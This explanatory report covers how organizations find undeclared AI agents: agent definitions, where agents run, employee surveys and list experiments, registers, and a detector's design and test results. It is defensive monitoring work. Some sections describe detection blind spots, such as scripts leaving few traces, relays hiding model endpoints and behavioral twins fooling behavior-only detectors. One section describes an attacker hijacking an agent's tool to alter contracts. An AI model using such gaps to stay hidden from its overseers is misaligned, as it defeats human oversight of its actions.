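# How organizations find AI agents they did not know were running

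## What an undiscovered AI agent is and where it can run

An undiscovered AI agent is software that uses a language model to act on an organization's data or systems but does not appear in the organization's records. An employee may have written it, a vendor may have switched it on in an update, or another agent may have created it. Organizations normally keep an asset inventory, which lists the hardware, software and services they run and an owner for each, and their security and legal work starts from that list. A program missing from it has no one assigned to patch it, limit its access or take responsibility for it. In September 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this point about unapproved AI in guidance from which ITPro took the headline *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*.

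### The three parts of an agent

An AI agent consists of a language model, tools for taking actions, and a program that runs them in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a description of the available tools. The model outputs an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The program carries out the action with the matching tool and sends back the result, and the model outputs the next action. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) bases its open-source detector for Windows computers on a similar definition because it covers both commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

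A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. Software can have a model and a tool but lack the loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes the loop the deciding test for an agent because it lets the system change its approach after seeing what its last action did. A mail rule that sends each incoming message to a model for a summary and then files the summary is not an agent by that test, since it follows the same steps every time.

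The same product may be a plain chatbot for one employee and an agent for another, even though both uses fall under one inventory entry. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user turns on a Drive tool, gives a browser tool the Google login, or lets ChatGPT run code with an access token.

Agents also need less attention than chatbots. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote jointly, describes systems that operate without continuous human intervention once a person has set them up with a goal and a trigger. An agent triggered by a new email or a time of day can keep working for months after its owner last looked at it.

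### Unsanctioned and undiscovered

Shadow IT is the older name for technology that people use at work without the IT department's approval, and many sources now call the AI version "shadow AI". Both terms mix up whether anyone approved the software with whether anyone knows about it. The NCSC's 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, defines the term as the "unknown assets" in use within an organization, while Canale and Soulis take a definition from the research literature that is based on formal approval.

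An unsanctioned agent is one that the organization has not approved. An undiscovered agent is one missing from its records, whether or not anyone would have approved it. AI software of any kind can fall into any of four positions:

| | In the organization's records | Missing from the records |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved, or within the rules** | A coding agent that IT bought and listed, with a named owner | An AI feature that a vendor switched on inside approved software |
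| **Not approved** | A public AI tool that the security team monitors and has chosen not to block | A system that staff built for themselves and told nobody about |

Apart from the coding agent, the examples come from *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with managers at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Vendors had turned on AI features in products the operators already used, and one manager found the mention of AI "embedded in small text". No employee had broken a rule, and nobody had assessed the feature. Elsewhere, the security team knew which public AI services staff used and preferred monitoring that use to banning it, partly because a ban might push it onto personal phones. Some staff had built their own systems for querying documents, and management heard about these when the staff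 wanted to share them.

These were features, chat tools and prototypes. None of the managers reported an unsanctioned agent, and several were confident that they had none. This is weak evidence that there were none, because senior people can describe only what they have heard about, and they had heard about home-made systems late. In the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, by contrast, 82% of respondents had found at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT had not known about.

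An organization has to search for undiscovered agents, whereas it has to decide what to do about an unsanctioned agent already on its list. The search has to cover approved and unapproved agents together, because nothing in a running program shows whether anyone approved it.

### Where agents run

An agent on an employee's computer runs under that employee's account, with access to the same files and often the same saved logins. While it runs, the operating system lists its process and network connections. A packaged product also leaves an installation record, configuration folders and a history of use. On one workstation, Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, with a short Python script that behaved the same way. Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence they looked for, while the script left two: a connection to the model and the command shell it had started.

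Some browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet, come with an agent, and extensions can add one to ordinary browsers. The agent works in sites where the employee is already signed in, so it needs no password of its own, and those sites log its clicks as the employee's. The remaining traces are the browser or extension's entry in the list of installed software, and web traffic to the vendor. That traffic can look much like the traffic of someone chatting with the vendor's assistant.

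Some agents run inside a vendor's business application, such as an office suite or a customer database. The agent acts with the permissions of the user who calls on it or with permissions the application already has. It may add nothing new to the laptop or the network, so an administrator has to check the application's settings, its release notes and its audit log, if the vendor provides one.

A developer can start an agent in the organization's cloud account, usually under a service account, which is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. The cloud provider logs the creation of that identity, many of its calls and the cost. Only someone with access to these logs can use them, and the organization may be unable to open those of the unmanaged cloud accounts that developers use for testing, which NCSC counts as shadow IT. An agent can also run inside a service that the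 organization already operates, using that service's credentials. *Shadow Agents* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, argues that the agent's calls to a model then look like the ordinary internal traffic of an approved system. The change that introduced the agent may be three lines of code.

An automated software pipeline is the chain of jobs that tests, builds and releases code whenever a developer submits a change. An agent in a pipeline often runs for a few minutes on a temporary machine that is then deleted, using the access token that the pipeline issues to the job. The code repository keeps the file that defines the job and any changes the agent proposed, and the pipeline keeps a log for some time. GitHub's cloud coding agent also edits and tests code away from the developer's laptop and leaves no trace on it.

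Other agents run wholly on a vendor's servers. Anthropic's *Desktop extensions* explains that when an employee connects Claude to an outside service by web address, Claude reaches the service from Anthropic's infrastructure, and each team member connects with their own account. If that service is also in the cloud, the traffic never passes through the company's network. The best trace is often the OAuth grant, a user's permission for one application to act on their data in another without being given their password. The service that holds the data records the grant, and the company's administrators can read that record if they manage the service.

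### Routes to a model

Every agent has to reach a model, so an obvious thing to look for is the model endpoint, the network address a program connects to when it uses a model. Some agents connect directly to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Others connect through a reseller, and the logs then contain the reseller's address instead. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their clouds. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models behind one address, so a connection log contains OpenRouter's name whichever model the agent used.

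A company may also run a gateway, a server that forwards its agents' requests to providers and can log and limit them. Approved and unapproved agents then send requests to the same address, and the log can distinguish them only if each agent has its own key. Relays work similarly but can use any domain name their operators choose. A program such as Ollama runs the model on the same machine as the agent, so no request to a model leaves the computer.

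Canale and Soulis note that most agents read the address they connect to from a single setting, so a user can switch an agent from a provider to a relay by editing one line. That setting is also a trace that a search of settings can find. Canale and Soulis's detector matches connections against a catalog, a maintained list of known AI products and endpoints. Of the catalog's 184 endpoint entries, 50 belong to model providers, and the rest belong to resellers, gateways, relays, developer tools and other services.

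### What an MCP server does

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools that someone else wrote. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The agent's program, called the host, connects to each server, gets its list of tools and passes the list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the host sends the call to the right server and returns the result to the model.

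The official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes local servers from remote ones. A local server runs on the same machine as the host, so a network monitor doesn't record the messages between them. A searcher can find the server's process and, usually, an entry in a configuration file. The Model Context Protocol setup guide warns that the server runs with the user's account permissions. The host reaches a remote server over the web, often with an OAuth token or a key. The standard calls for the host to identify itself in every request, so the server's log may name the product, although users can turn this identification off.

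An MCP server has no loop of its own and is not an agent, but its presence suggests that one is nearby. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) counted 124,267 distinct servers across 17 marketplaces, far too many to list by hand. It is less clear how far they have spread beyond programmers. Tang and colleagues found that 85% of tools serve fields other than developer tooling, while Stein, using a smaller collection that ended in February 2026, assigned 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads to software work. The first study classified tools by what they do, and the second by the occupation whose tasks they support. Downloads are the closer measure of use, so it makes sense to start a search on developers' machines and then extend it to others.

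### How agents differ from earlier unapproved software

People who adopt unapproved software rarely mean harm. The NCSC attributes most unapproved use to staff whose official tools cannot do the job. A typical example is a personal file-sharing account. It holds company data where IT cannot protect it, but it does little until a person uses it.

An agent acts with the permissions of whoever started it, and logs often record its actions under that person's name. In one scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent with broad access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity did everything. NCSC warned in September 2026 that anyone who exploits an agent can gain the data, services and privileges it held, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow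 AI Creates New Security Risks*. The risk is greater when an agent runs unattended, because its access token may still work after its owner has changed jobs.

Agents also create software. A coding agent asked to automate a weekly report may write a script, schedule it, install a package and set up an MCP server, all with the user's permissions and without a request to IT. Some of that software may itself call an AI model and take actions, and Canale and Soulis base a model of growth on this possibility. Stein detected AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Those figures cover tools that people made with an agent's help. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often software made by agents creates more software with no person involved.

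### An example: the sales inbox

Suppose an analyst in a sales department writes a Python script of about sixty lines. It runs every fifteen minutes on the analyst's laptop, collects new messages from the shared sales inbox and sends each one to a commercial provider's model, along with tools to search the customer database, read a record, change a record and add a follow-up task. A customer writes that their firm has moved. The model searches for the firm, finds two similar names, reads both records, picks the one whose email address matches and changes the postal address. Each step depends on the result of the one before, which makes the script an agent. The analyst pays the provider with a company card and has told one teammate about the script, but not IT.

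The agent is both unsanctioned and undiscovered. It leaves these traces:

- Employee's computer: the script file, a scheduled task and, for some seconds in each quarter of an hour, a Python process with a connection to the model. There is no installation record for the agent. All four tools are web requests, so the script starts no command shell and escapes the rule by which Canale and Soulis's detector labels a program a probable agent. A scan at the right moment could still catch the connection.
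- Network: encrypted connections to the model provider, the mail service and the customer database, provided the laptop is in the office or sends its traffic through a company proxy.
- Sign-ins and permissions: two OAuth grants in the analyst's name, one for the inbox and one for the customer database.
- Business application: edits to customer records under the analyst's name, in bursts fifteen minutes apart, some of them during meetings.
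- Cloud accounts and code: nothing, unless the analyst saves the script in a company repository.
- Purchases: a small monthly charge from the model provider, with no mention of the inbox.
- People: the analyst and the teammate, who may answer "no" to a question about AI agents because they think of it as a script.
- Asset inventory: the laptop, and perhaps Python.

If the analyst moves the script to a personal cloud account so that it runs when the laptop is shut, the scheduled task and the office network traffic disappear, but the grants, the edits and the card charge remain.

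## Asking employees and security teams

The sales analyst and one teammate know about the script that edits the customer database, so a security team could learn about it by asking either of them. Asking requires no software, and it can reveal an agent on a personal laptop or in a private cloud account that the company's monitoring can't reach. But it works only if people know they are running an agent, recognize it from the question's wording, and are willing to say so.

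Organizations ask in four main ways:

| Method | What people provide | What the organization gets | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Answers without names | An estimate of how many people run agents | The location of every agent |
| Declaration form | A signed answer, for instance once a year | Names and short descriptions | Agents started after the signing date |
| Register | An entry for each agent when someone creates it | An owner, a purpose and a list of permissions | Agents whose creators skip the step or think it does not apply to them |
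| Amnesty | A disclosure by a deadline, in return for a promise of no punishment | Agents that people had kept quiet about | Agents whose owners distrust the promise or have left |

A company with 2,000 employees might learn from an anonymous survey that about 100 of them run an agent, but not who they are. If the company has only 12 agents on record, it then knows to look for many more.

### Surveys of employees

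One of the largest surveys of AI at work is a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?* Canale and Soulis report that 58% of employees in the study regularly used AI tools for work, and that free public tools (70%) were more common than tools provided by employers (42%). About 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

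An earlier survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, from 2024, had similar results for the chatbot period. According to Canale and Soulis, it covered 31,000 people and found that 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work. Among those users, 78% brought their own tools, and 52% were reluctant to admit using AI for their most important tasks.

Newer surveys report different rates of AI use, largely because they cover different people. In a Gallup poll described in *AI at Work, Quantified*, half of all US workers had used AI at work at least a few times in the past year. The software company Glean surveyed 6,000 full-time "digital workers" in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia for *The Work AI Index* (2026), and 87% used AI. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* puts the figure at 94% among US knowledge workers. A hospital or supermarket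 chain that applied Glean's or Atlassian's figure to its own staff would badly overestimate their AI use.

Figures for secrecy vary even more. *Employees are using AI at work but hiding it from their bosses* (Braun, 2025) reports a survey in which nearly one-third of workers kept their AI use secret from their employer. Tech.co's *Gen Z Most Likely to Sneakily Use AI Without Telling the Boss* reports that 45% of US workers surveyed by the payroll company Gusto had used AI tools without first asking their manager's permission. Atlassian found that roughly three in four knowledge workers talked openly about their AI use with managers and peers. These results can all be true. Someone who starts using a tool without permission but tells colleagues about it belongs in Gusto's 45%, even though they kept nothing secret. The Melbourne study's 61% may include people who are usually open but once kept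 quiet about using AI for a report.

These figures don't separate agents from chatbots, since users of either would say they use AI at work. They show that many people use AI without telling their employer, which makes undiscovered agents likely, but they can't be used to estimate how many there are.

### Surveys of IT and security staff

Surveys about agents mostly question managers and technical staff. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa by the data-protection company Veeam. In 67% of the organizations, and 79% of those in Germany, employees were creating autonomous AI workflows that IT could not fully track. An IT team may know who runs a workflow but have no log of what it does, so the 67% may include organizations that already have these workflows on a list.

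A January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, comes closer to measuring discovery. It collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals. Of these, 68% reported high confidence that they could see the AI agents in their organization. The 82% who had found an unknown agent or workflow within a year come from this survey, and 41% of all respondents had done so more than once. Respondents most often found them in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and platforms for building on language models (47%), followed by business applications with built-in automation (40%) and workflows created by developers (40%).

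Eighty-two percent of respondents reported finding an unknown agent during the year, but the press release's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" them. If a security team finds its company's only unknown agent in March and adds it to the inventory, the company has none by December but still counts toward the 82%. A company that has twenty unknown agents running but never searches for them counts toward the other 18%. The share of companies with an unknown agent today could therefore be higher or lower than 82%, and the share that found one depends on how hard they looked. The figure also treats a company that found one agent the same as a company that found a hundred.

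At least half of the respondents must have reported both high confidence and finding agents they did not know about, because 68% and 82% add up to 150%. Cloud Security Alliance concludes that their confidence was misplaced, which is probably true of some. Others may be confident because they search regularly and have seen the search work. It would help to know how each agent was found, since finding one in a routine scan is better evidence of a working search than finding it after it deleted a customer's records.

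People decided for themselves whether to fill in the online survey, and someone who has just found an unknown agent has more reason to do so than someone who has never thought about the subject. If the 418 respondents were a random sample, the 82% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but no formula gives the size of the error from self-selection. Token Security, which sells software for discovering AI agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the association, whose own analysts handled the data. A sponsor can affect the result through the choice of questions alone. Asking about any "agent or workflow" makes a "yes" more likely than asking only about agents, and so does asking about a whole year. The survey is good evidence that security teams often come across agents they did not know about, but the 82% should not be applied to companies in general.

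### Why people leave agents out

Some people leave an agent out of their answers because they don't know about it or, like the sales analyst, don't call it an agent. A survey can reduce this problem by describing what the software does. Asking "Have you set up anything that uses ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot or a similar model to send messages or change records while you are doing something else?" will find more agents than asking "Do you use AI agents?"

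Questions are even harder to interpret when they use labels that imply wrongdoing. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, asked students whether they had used AI to cheat. About 9% said yes, and another 9% said they had used the tools but did not know whether it was cheating. One student who had ChatGPT write an essay plan said it was not cheating, while another who had only asked it questions when stuck said it was. Employees asked whether they run "unapproved" agents face the same difficulty, especially if the company's policy predates agents.

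Other people know and keep quiet. Some workers in Braun's article saw AI as a "secret advantage" over their colleagues. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025), a study of consulting firms, links concealment to the legal risks of the tools. Colleagues may also think less of someone who discloses using AI. In an Atlassian experiment, nearly 1,000 US knowledge workers judged a hypothetical colleague's work. When the colleague disclosed using AI, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend that person for a prominent project and rated them as much lazier, although the work was identical. An employee whose agent does a daily task unattended may expect an even worse reaction.

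Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, which *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes as answering sensitive questions in ways others will view favorably. It can also lead people to overreport. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas notes that workers whose employer encourages AI may claim to use it more than they do. A company that promotes AI may therefore overcount the use of approved tools and undercount the use of unapproved ones in the same survey.

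### Asking indirectly

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, tried to measure under-reporting by asking 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. When the researchers asked other students to explain the gap, they mostly pointed to shame and worries about seeming less competent, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* The researchers concluded that social desirability bias was a key cause.

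Imas thinks the true figure is close to 90% but acknowledges that the team had no record of what students did on their computers. Students may overestimate how much their peers use AI, because people talk about it constantly. Part of the gap may also come from the question rather than dishonesty. Imas describes it as a question about a "representative friend". If 60% of students use AI, that friend is a user, and every respondent could truthfully answer yes. The study shows that students find AI use embarrassing, but not how many hide it.

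In a list experiment, employees answer about themselves instead of guessing about other people. Suppose a company randomly divides 2,000 employees into two groups of 1,000. Each person in the first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I travel to work by train" and "I speak a second language", and reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with a fifth statement added: "I run a program that uses AI to act on company data, and IT does not know about it."

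Say the first group's average is 1.80 and the second group's is 1.92. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, so the difference of 0.12 comes from the fifth statement:

1.92 − 1.80 = 0.12, or about 12% of employees.

That would be 240 people across the company. An employee who answers "2" does not reveal which statements are true, since it could be any two of them.

The harmless statements that protect privacy also add random variation, which makes the estimate much less precise. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error in this example is roughly 9 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 21%. With 100 people in each group, the margin would be about 28 points and the result would be useless. A margin of 5 points would require about 3,200 people in each group, so only large organizations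 can use the method to count agents.

The method also works only if people count honestly and the sensitive statement does not change how they answer the others. Someone for whom all five statements are true has no protection, because answering "5" reveals that the sensitive one is true. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, reduced this risk by including one harmless statement that most people would accept and one that most would reject. Newton combined the lowest and highest answers into one option, so choosing it did not reveal whether the sensitive statement was true.

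Both studies found large gaps between indirect estimates of cheating and direct admissions. Nguyen and Goto studied 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. Students shown only harmless statements said that 1.821 of them applied on average, compared with 2.058 for students whose list also included a statement about cheating with ChatGPT. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated, while only 9.6% admitted it when asked directly. In Newton's UK survey of August 2024, the figures were 21.9% and 8.9%. In both studies the indirect estimate is more than twice the direct one, but it has a margin of about 13 points, so the real gap could be much smaller. Still, the two studies gave nearly the same result in different countries.

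Newton's participants came from a paid online panel that promised anonymity, and the direct question still produced the lower figure. Employees have more reason to doubt such a promise from their employer. When an anonymous survey comes through a work account and asks for department and job title, a cautious employee may assume the company can identify them.

Nguyen and Goto also asked about plans to cheat in the future, and the two methods gave similar rates, 21.6% and 22.5%. The students were apparently more willing to admit an intention than a past offence. If employees behave the same way, a company could learn something by asking who wants or plans to automate a task with AI, though this is only a guess from one result about students. Both experiments concern cheating in education, where punishment can include expulsion, and their ratios do not carry over to agents at work.

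Indirect survey methods can't locate an agent, because they hide who gave which answer. Comparing departments could in principle show where to search first, but estimates for small groups can be far off. Nguyen and Goto's figures imply that minus 10% of newly enrolled women had cheated. Respondents can also misunderstand the instructions. In Newton's pilot, many participants failed a practice question in which only the fifth statement was true, because they entered "5", its position in the list, instead of 1, the number of true statements. A company that tries an indirect survey should include a practice question and test the survey on a few dozen people first.

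### How far IT chiefs underestimate shadow IT

Even if employees hold back, the head of IT might have a good overall idea of what is running. Research on shadow IT is often cited as showing the opposite. Canale and Soulis write that a systematic review of 107 studies "concludes" that chief information officers (CIOs) vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT. The review, *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), does say this, but as background in its introduction, and the only source it cites for the statement is a 2015 news article, not the 107 studies.

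TechCentral.ie's *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015) reports a measurement by the network equipment maker Cisco. CIOs estimated that their organizations used an average of 51 cloud services, but Cisco counted 730 in the network traffic, about 14 times as many. According to Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, the data came from large corporate customers in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia between January 2013 and July 2015. Cisco said the ratio had doubled in a year and predicted it would reach 20 by the end of 2015. In a follow-up, Cisco's *The Shadow IT Dilemma*, the estimate was 91 and the count was 1,220, a slightly lower ratio of about 13.

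This is better evidence than a survey in one respect, because Cisco compared what people believed with what its equipment recorded. But the customers had signed up for a service that looks for unapproved cloud use, so they may have had more of it than most companies, and Cisco published the results to promote that service. A count of services also treats a database full of customer records the same as a website that one employee tried once, and a CIO asked for an estimate may not have thought of such websites at all. Cisco's follow-up figures imply that CIOs were unaware of more than 90% of the services in use. CIO Dive quotes Andras Cser, an analyst at Forrester Research, whose estimates of shadow IT were lower, closer to 30% to 40%.

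A decade ago, CIOs' guesses about how many cloud services their companies used were probably far too low, at least among Cisco's customers. Multiplying a company's list of agents by 14 would be a mistake, because cloud services and agents spread in different ways and CIOs in 2026 have been reading about shadow AI for three years. An audit should still not treat a CIO's estimate as evidence, even when the CIO is sincere.

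IT departments use unapproved software too. Cisco's follow-up cites research in which 83% of IT staff admitted doing so. Organizations that ask the IT team about everyone else's agents should also ask about the team's own scripts, many of which run with administrator rights.

### Declarations, registers and amnesties

To find a particular agent by asking employees, an organization needs to know who gave each answer. In a useful declaration, the sales analyst would state what the script does, which accounts and data it can reach, which provider's model it uses, where and when it runs, and who would look after it if the analyst left. The security team can then follow up by looking up the permissions the analyst granted, checking whether colleagues granted similar ones, and asking the analyst whether anyone has copied the script.

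The simplest way to ask employees is an annual form, but an employee can build an agent the day after signing it. A register is meant to close that gap by collecting the information when an agent is created. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that every new agent have a named owner, a documented purpose and a review of its permissions, whether a developer builds it or someone creates it with a button in an office application. If a platform requires these details before a user can publish an agent, registering it takes almost no extra effort. An analyst who writes a script on a laptop gets no such prompt, so the register depends on the analyst remembering and being willing to add it.

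Registers also go out of date. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, the register fills with agents that no longer run. Other agents change owners or gain permissions without their entries being updated. One remedy is to give every entry an expiry date and ask the owner to renew it. If nobody replies, the security team has found an agent without an owner.

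Whether employees register their agents depends on what happens afterward. Klotz and colleagues contrast shadow IT with "business-managed IT", which business departments run openly and in coordination with the IT department. Registering an agent is a way to move it from shadow IT to business-managed IT. But the same review lists slow IT departments among the causes of shadow IT. An employee who expects to have to switch off a useful agent for a four-month review has a good reason not to register it. Letting low-risk agents keep running during the review removes much of that reason.

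An amnesty is for agents that already exist. For a set period, perhaps a month, employees can disclose them without punishment. The organization should state the limits clearly, including whether the amnesty covers an agent that has already exposed customer data and whether managers will see the disclosures. Employees with the most serious problems are the most likely to check these terms. Newton's students held back even when promised anonymity, and employees who use an amnesty have to give their names to the people who could discipline them. How the organization treats the first few employees who come forward therefore matters a great deal, because their colleagues will notice.

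No published study appears to compare the results of a register or an amnesty with a full count of an organization's agents. An organization can do a rough check by finding agents another way, such as by scanning computers, and counting how many their owners had already declared. If a scan finds 40 agents and 10 were already in the register, the register covers about 25% of that kind of agent. Coverage may be much lower for agents the scan could not detect.

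## Searching employees' computers

Most organizations manage their laptops centrally and can install a search program on all of them. The program can find agents that nobody declared and identify the computer and usually the user. Canale and Soulis explain in detail how this works in their paper on Agent Detector, a program they built for Windows. They classify the traces that agents leave, argue that some are misleading on their own, and compare Agent Detector with simpler detectors.

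### Six layers of evidence

Agent Detector collects six layers of evidence. The table lists them and shows how Claude Code and the short Python script differed on Canale and Soulis's test laptop.

| Layer | What a scan reads | Claude Code | Home-made script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, folder and publisher's signature | Its own program, in a known folder | Only the name of Python itself |
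| Running processes | Active programs and the programs they started | Two kinds of command shell | One command shell |
| Connections | Remote addresses and local ports in use | Anthropic's model service | Anthropic's model service |
| Installation | Installed programs, extensions and packages | An editor extension, a package and a launcher | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings folders, MCP server entries and model addresses | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
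| History | Records of programs run and dates of last use | Recent activity in its project folder | Nothing |

Processes and connections exist only while an agent is running, but the other four layers can show that someone installed or used an agent last week. Once the Python script stops, the only trace left is Windows' record that Python ran, and Python runs many programs unrelated to AI. Ordinary software inventories rely on program identity and installation records, so they would list Claude Code but not the script.

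A scan also needs enough permissions. On the test laptop, a scan with a normal user's rights could not read other users' processes or Windows' records of past programs. The detector is meant to run with system rights, and its report lists anything it could not read. Without that list, a report from a scan that lacked permissions would look the same as one from a laptop with no agents.

Canale and Soulis divide the AI software found on computers into nine classes. In this table, "main" means the layer usually provides strong evidence of the class, and "some" means the evidence is weaker or occasional.

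| Class | Identity | Processes | Connections | Installation | Configuration | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents (Claude Code) | Main | Main | Main | Some | Main | Main |
| Desktop agents (Claude Desktop) | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Code editors built around AI (Cursor) | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| AI extensions for other code editors (Cline) | Some | Some | Main | Main | Main | Some |
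| Programs that run models locally (Ollama) | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Browsers and extensions with agents (Comet) | Main | Some | None | Main | Some | Main |
| Frameworks for building agents (CrewAI) | None | Some | Main | Main | Some | None |
| Home-made agents | None | Main | Main | None | Some | None |
| Supporting software (MCP servers) | Some | Main | Some | Some | Main | None |

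The ratings come from experience building the detector's catalog, so they do not measure how often a scan would succeed. An agent can belong to several classes. Claude Code, for example, can run inside a code editor and start MCP servers. Browsers have "none" under connections because the detector is designed to ignore browser traffic, which companies' web proxies already monitor.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

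Security products often catch unknown malware by its behavior, and the same approach seems suited to agents without a product name. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but ordinary software does this too. For example, the common command `npm install`, which developers use to add a package, downloads files over an encrypted connection and may run installation scripts in a command shell.

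Canale and Soulis make this problem precise with what they call behavioral twins. For a program *p*, let β(*p*) be its behavior, such as the processes it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Let ι(*p*) be its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it connects to. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioral twins if

β(*a*) = β(*b*) and ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

If an agent and an ordinary program behave the same way, a detector that uses only behavior receives the same input for both and must give the same answer. It therefore either misses the agent or wrongly flags the ordinary program. For example, a script might contact Anthropic's model service and send commands to a shell. Changing the address it contacts to that of a public package index makes it an ordinary automation script with the same processes and the same pattern of connections.

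The paper calls the statement trivial. How much it matters in practice depends on how many ordinary programs are nearly indistinguishable from agents, and developers' machines have many of them.

The argument rules out detectors that only check which processes and connections exist, but not every detector based on behavior. A model's reply usually arrives in small pieces, and an agent's next command follows the end of the reply. An agent may also change its steps from one run to the next, while a simple script repeats them. A detector that measured such patterns could separate many real agents from real scripts, and researchers have had some success with the timing of network traffic.

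CrowdStrike, a security company, reports that agents now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as people do. But rules designed to catch attackers can miss an agent that updates customer records for its owner, because it may never do anything that looks like an attack.

A connection to a model provider shows that a program uses a model, but not that the program is an agent, because chat programs make the same connection. Agent Detector therefore looks for both a connection to a model and signs that the program acts on the computer.

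### From a connection to a finding

Agent Detector runs every hour. It reads information that Windows already keeps, sends nothing over the network during a scan, and does not read prompts or the contents of files. Each scan has eight steps:

1. Record the running processes, open connections, recently looked-up internet names, installed software, settings and history.
2. Compare each process with a catalog of 39 AI tools. A match starts a finding for that tool and user.
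3. Try to match each open connection to a model endpoint in the catalog, ignoring browsers. The detector first checks whether a listed name recently led to the remote address. If not, it checks whether the address belongs to a range that a provider reserves for its model service. A match marks the process as connected to a model.
4. Mark processes that use a model on the same computer, and check for settings that send requests to a different model address. If the catalog does not contain that address, report a possible relay.
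5. For each marked process, check whether it started a command shell or a similar program, either directly or through another program. If it did, add this to the tool's finding or, for an unknown program, report a "probable agent".
6. Attach any MCP server or automated browser to the nearest marked process that led to its launch. If there is none, report it separately.
7. Add traces of known tools from the installation records, settings and history.
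8. Combine the evidence into one finding per tool and user. The finding gives the tool's status (active, recently used, installed or left over from an old installation), the confidence of the match, and whether the organization has approved it.

The check for command shells runs only on programs that have already matched a model, so it skips an otherwise identical program that connects to a package index. A connection to an address range reserved for a model provider is enough for a medium-confidence finding. If the provider shares its addresses with other websites, the finding is low-confidence unless the program has also started a shell, which raises it to medium. Only findings of medium or high confidence trigger a warning to the security team or a notice to the user.

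### What the experiment found

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows 11 laptop, using 12 synthetic agents they wrote to cover different languages, providers and tools. None of the agents used a language model. Most contacted a real provider with an invalid key, received an error and ran a harmless shell command, which left the same traces as a working agent.

Three other cases were AI components that are not agents: a program that loads software for running models, an MCP server on its own, and a program that contacts a model but has no tools. The nine benign cases were three behavioral twins, five ordinary developer tasks such as building software, and a loop of commands that had inherited a setting containing a model address. Agent Detector scanned each case three times in about half a minute, and the whole set was repeated five times.

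They compared it with three simpler detectors. One looks for the file names of known AI programs. The "interpreter rule" flags an interpreter such as Python if it has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. The "any-process rule" applies the same test to all programs.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were agents, and recall is the share of agents the detector flagged. Neither measure includes the AI components. A case counts as flagged if the detector caught it in at least three of the five runs. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

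| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Benign cases flagged (of 9) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% (0–26%) |
| Interpreter rule | 9 | 4 | 69% (39–91%) | 75% (43–95%) |
| Any-process rule | 10 | 4 | 71% (42–92%) | 83% (52–98%) |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% (74–100%) | 100% (74–100%) |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`, but missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser without a shell. Among the laptop's own software, the any-process rule flagged a real coding agent, but also the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer. The file-name detector could not have detected any of the synthetic agents, because none of them had a product name.

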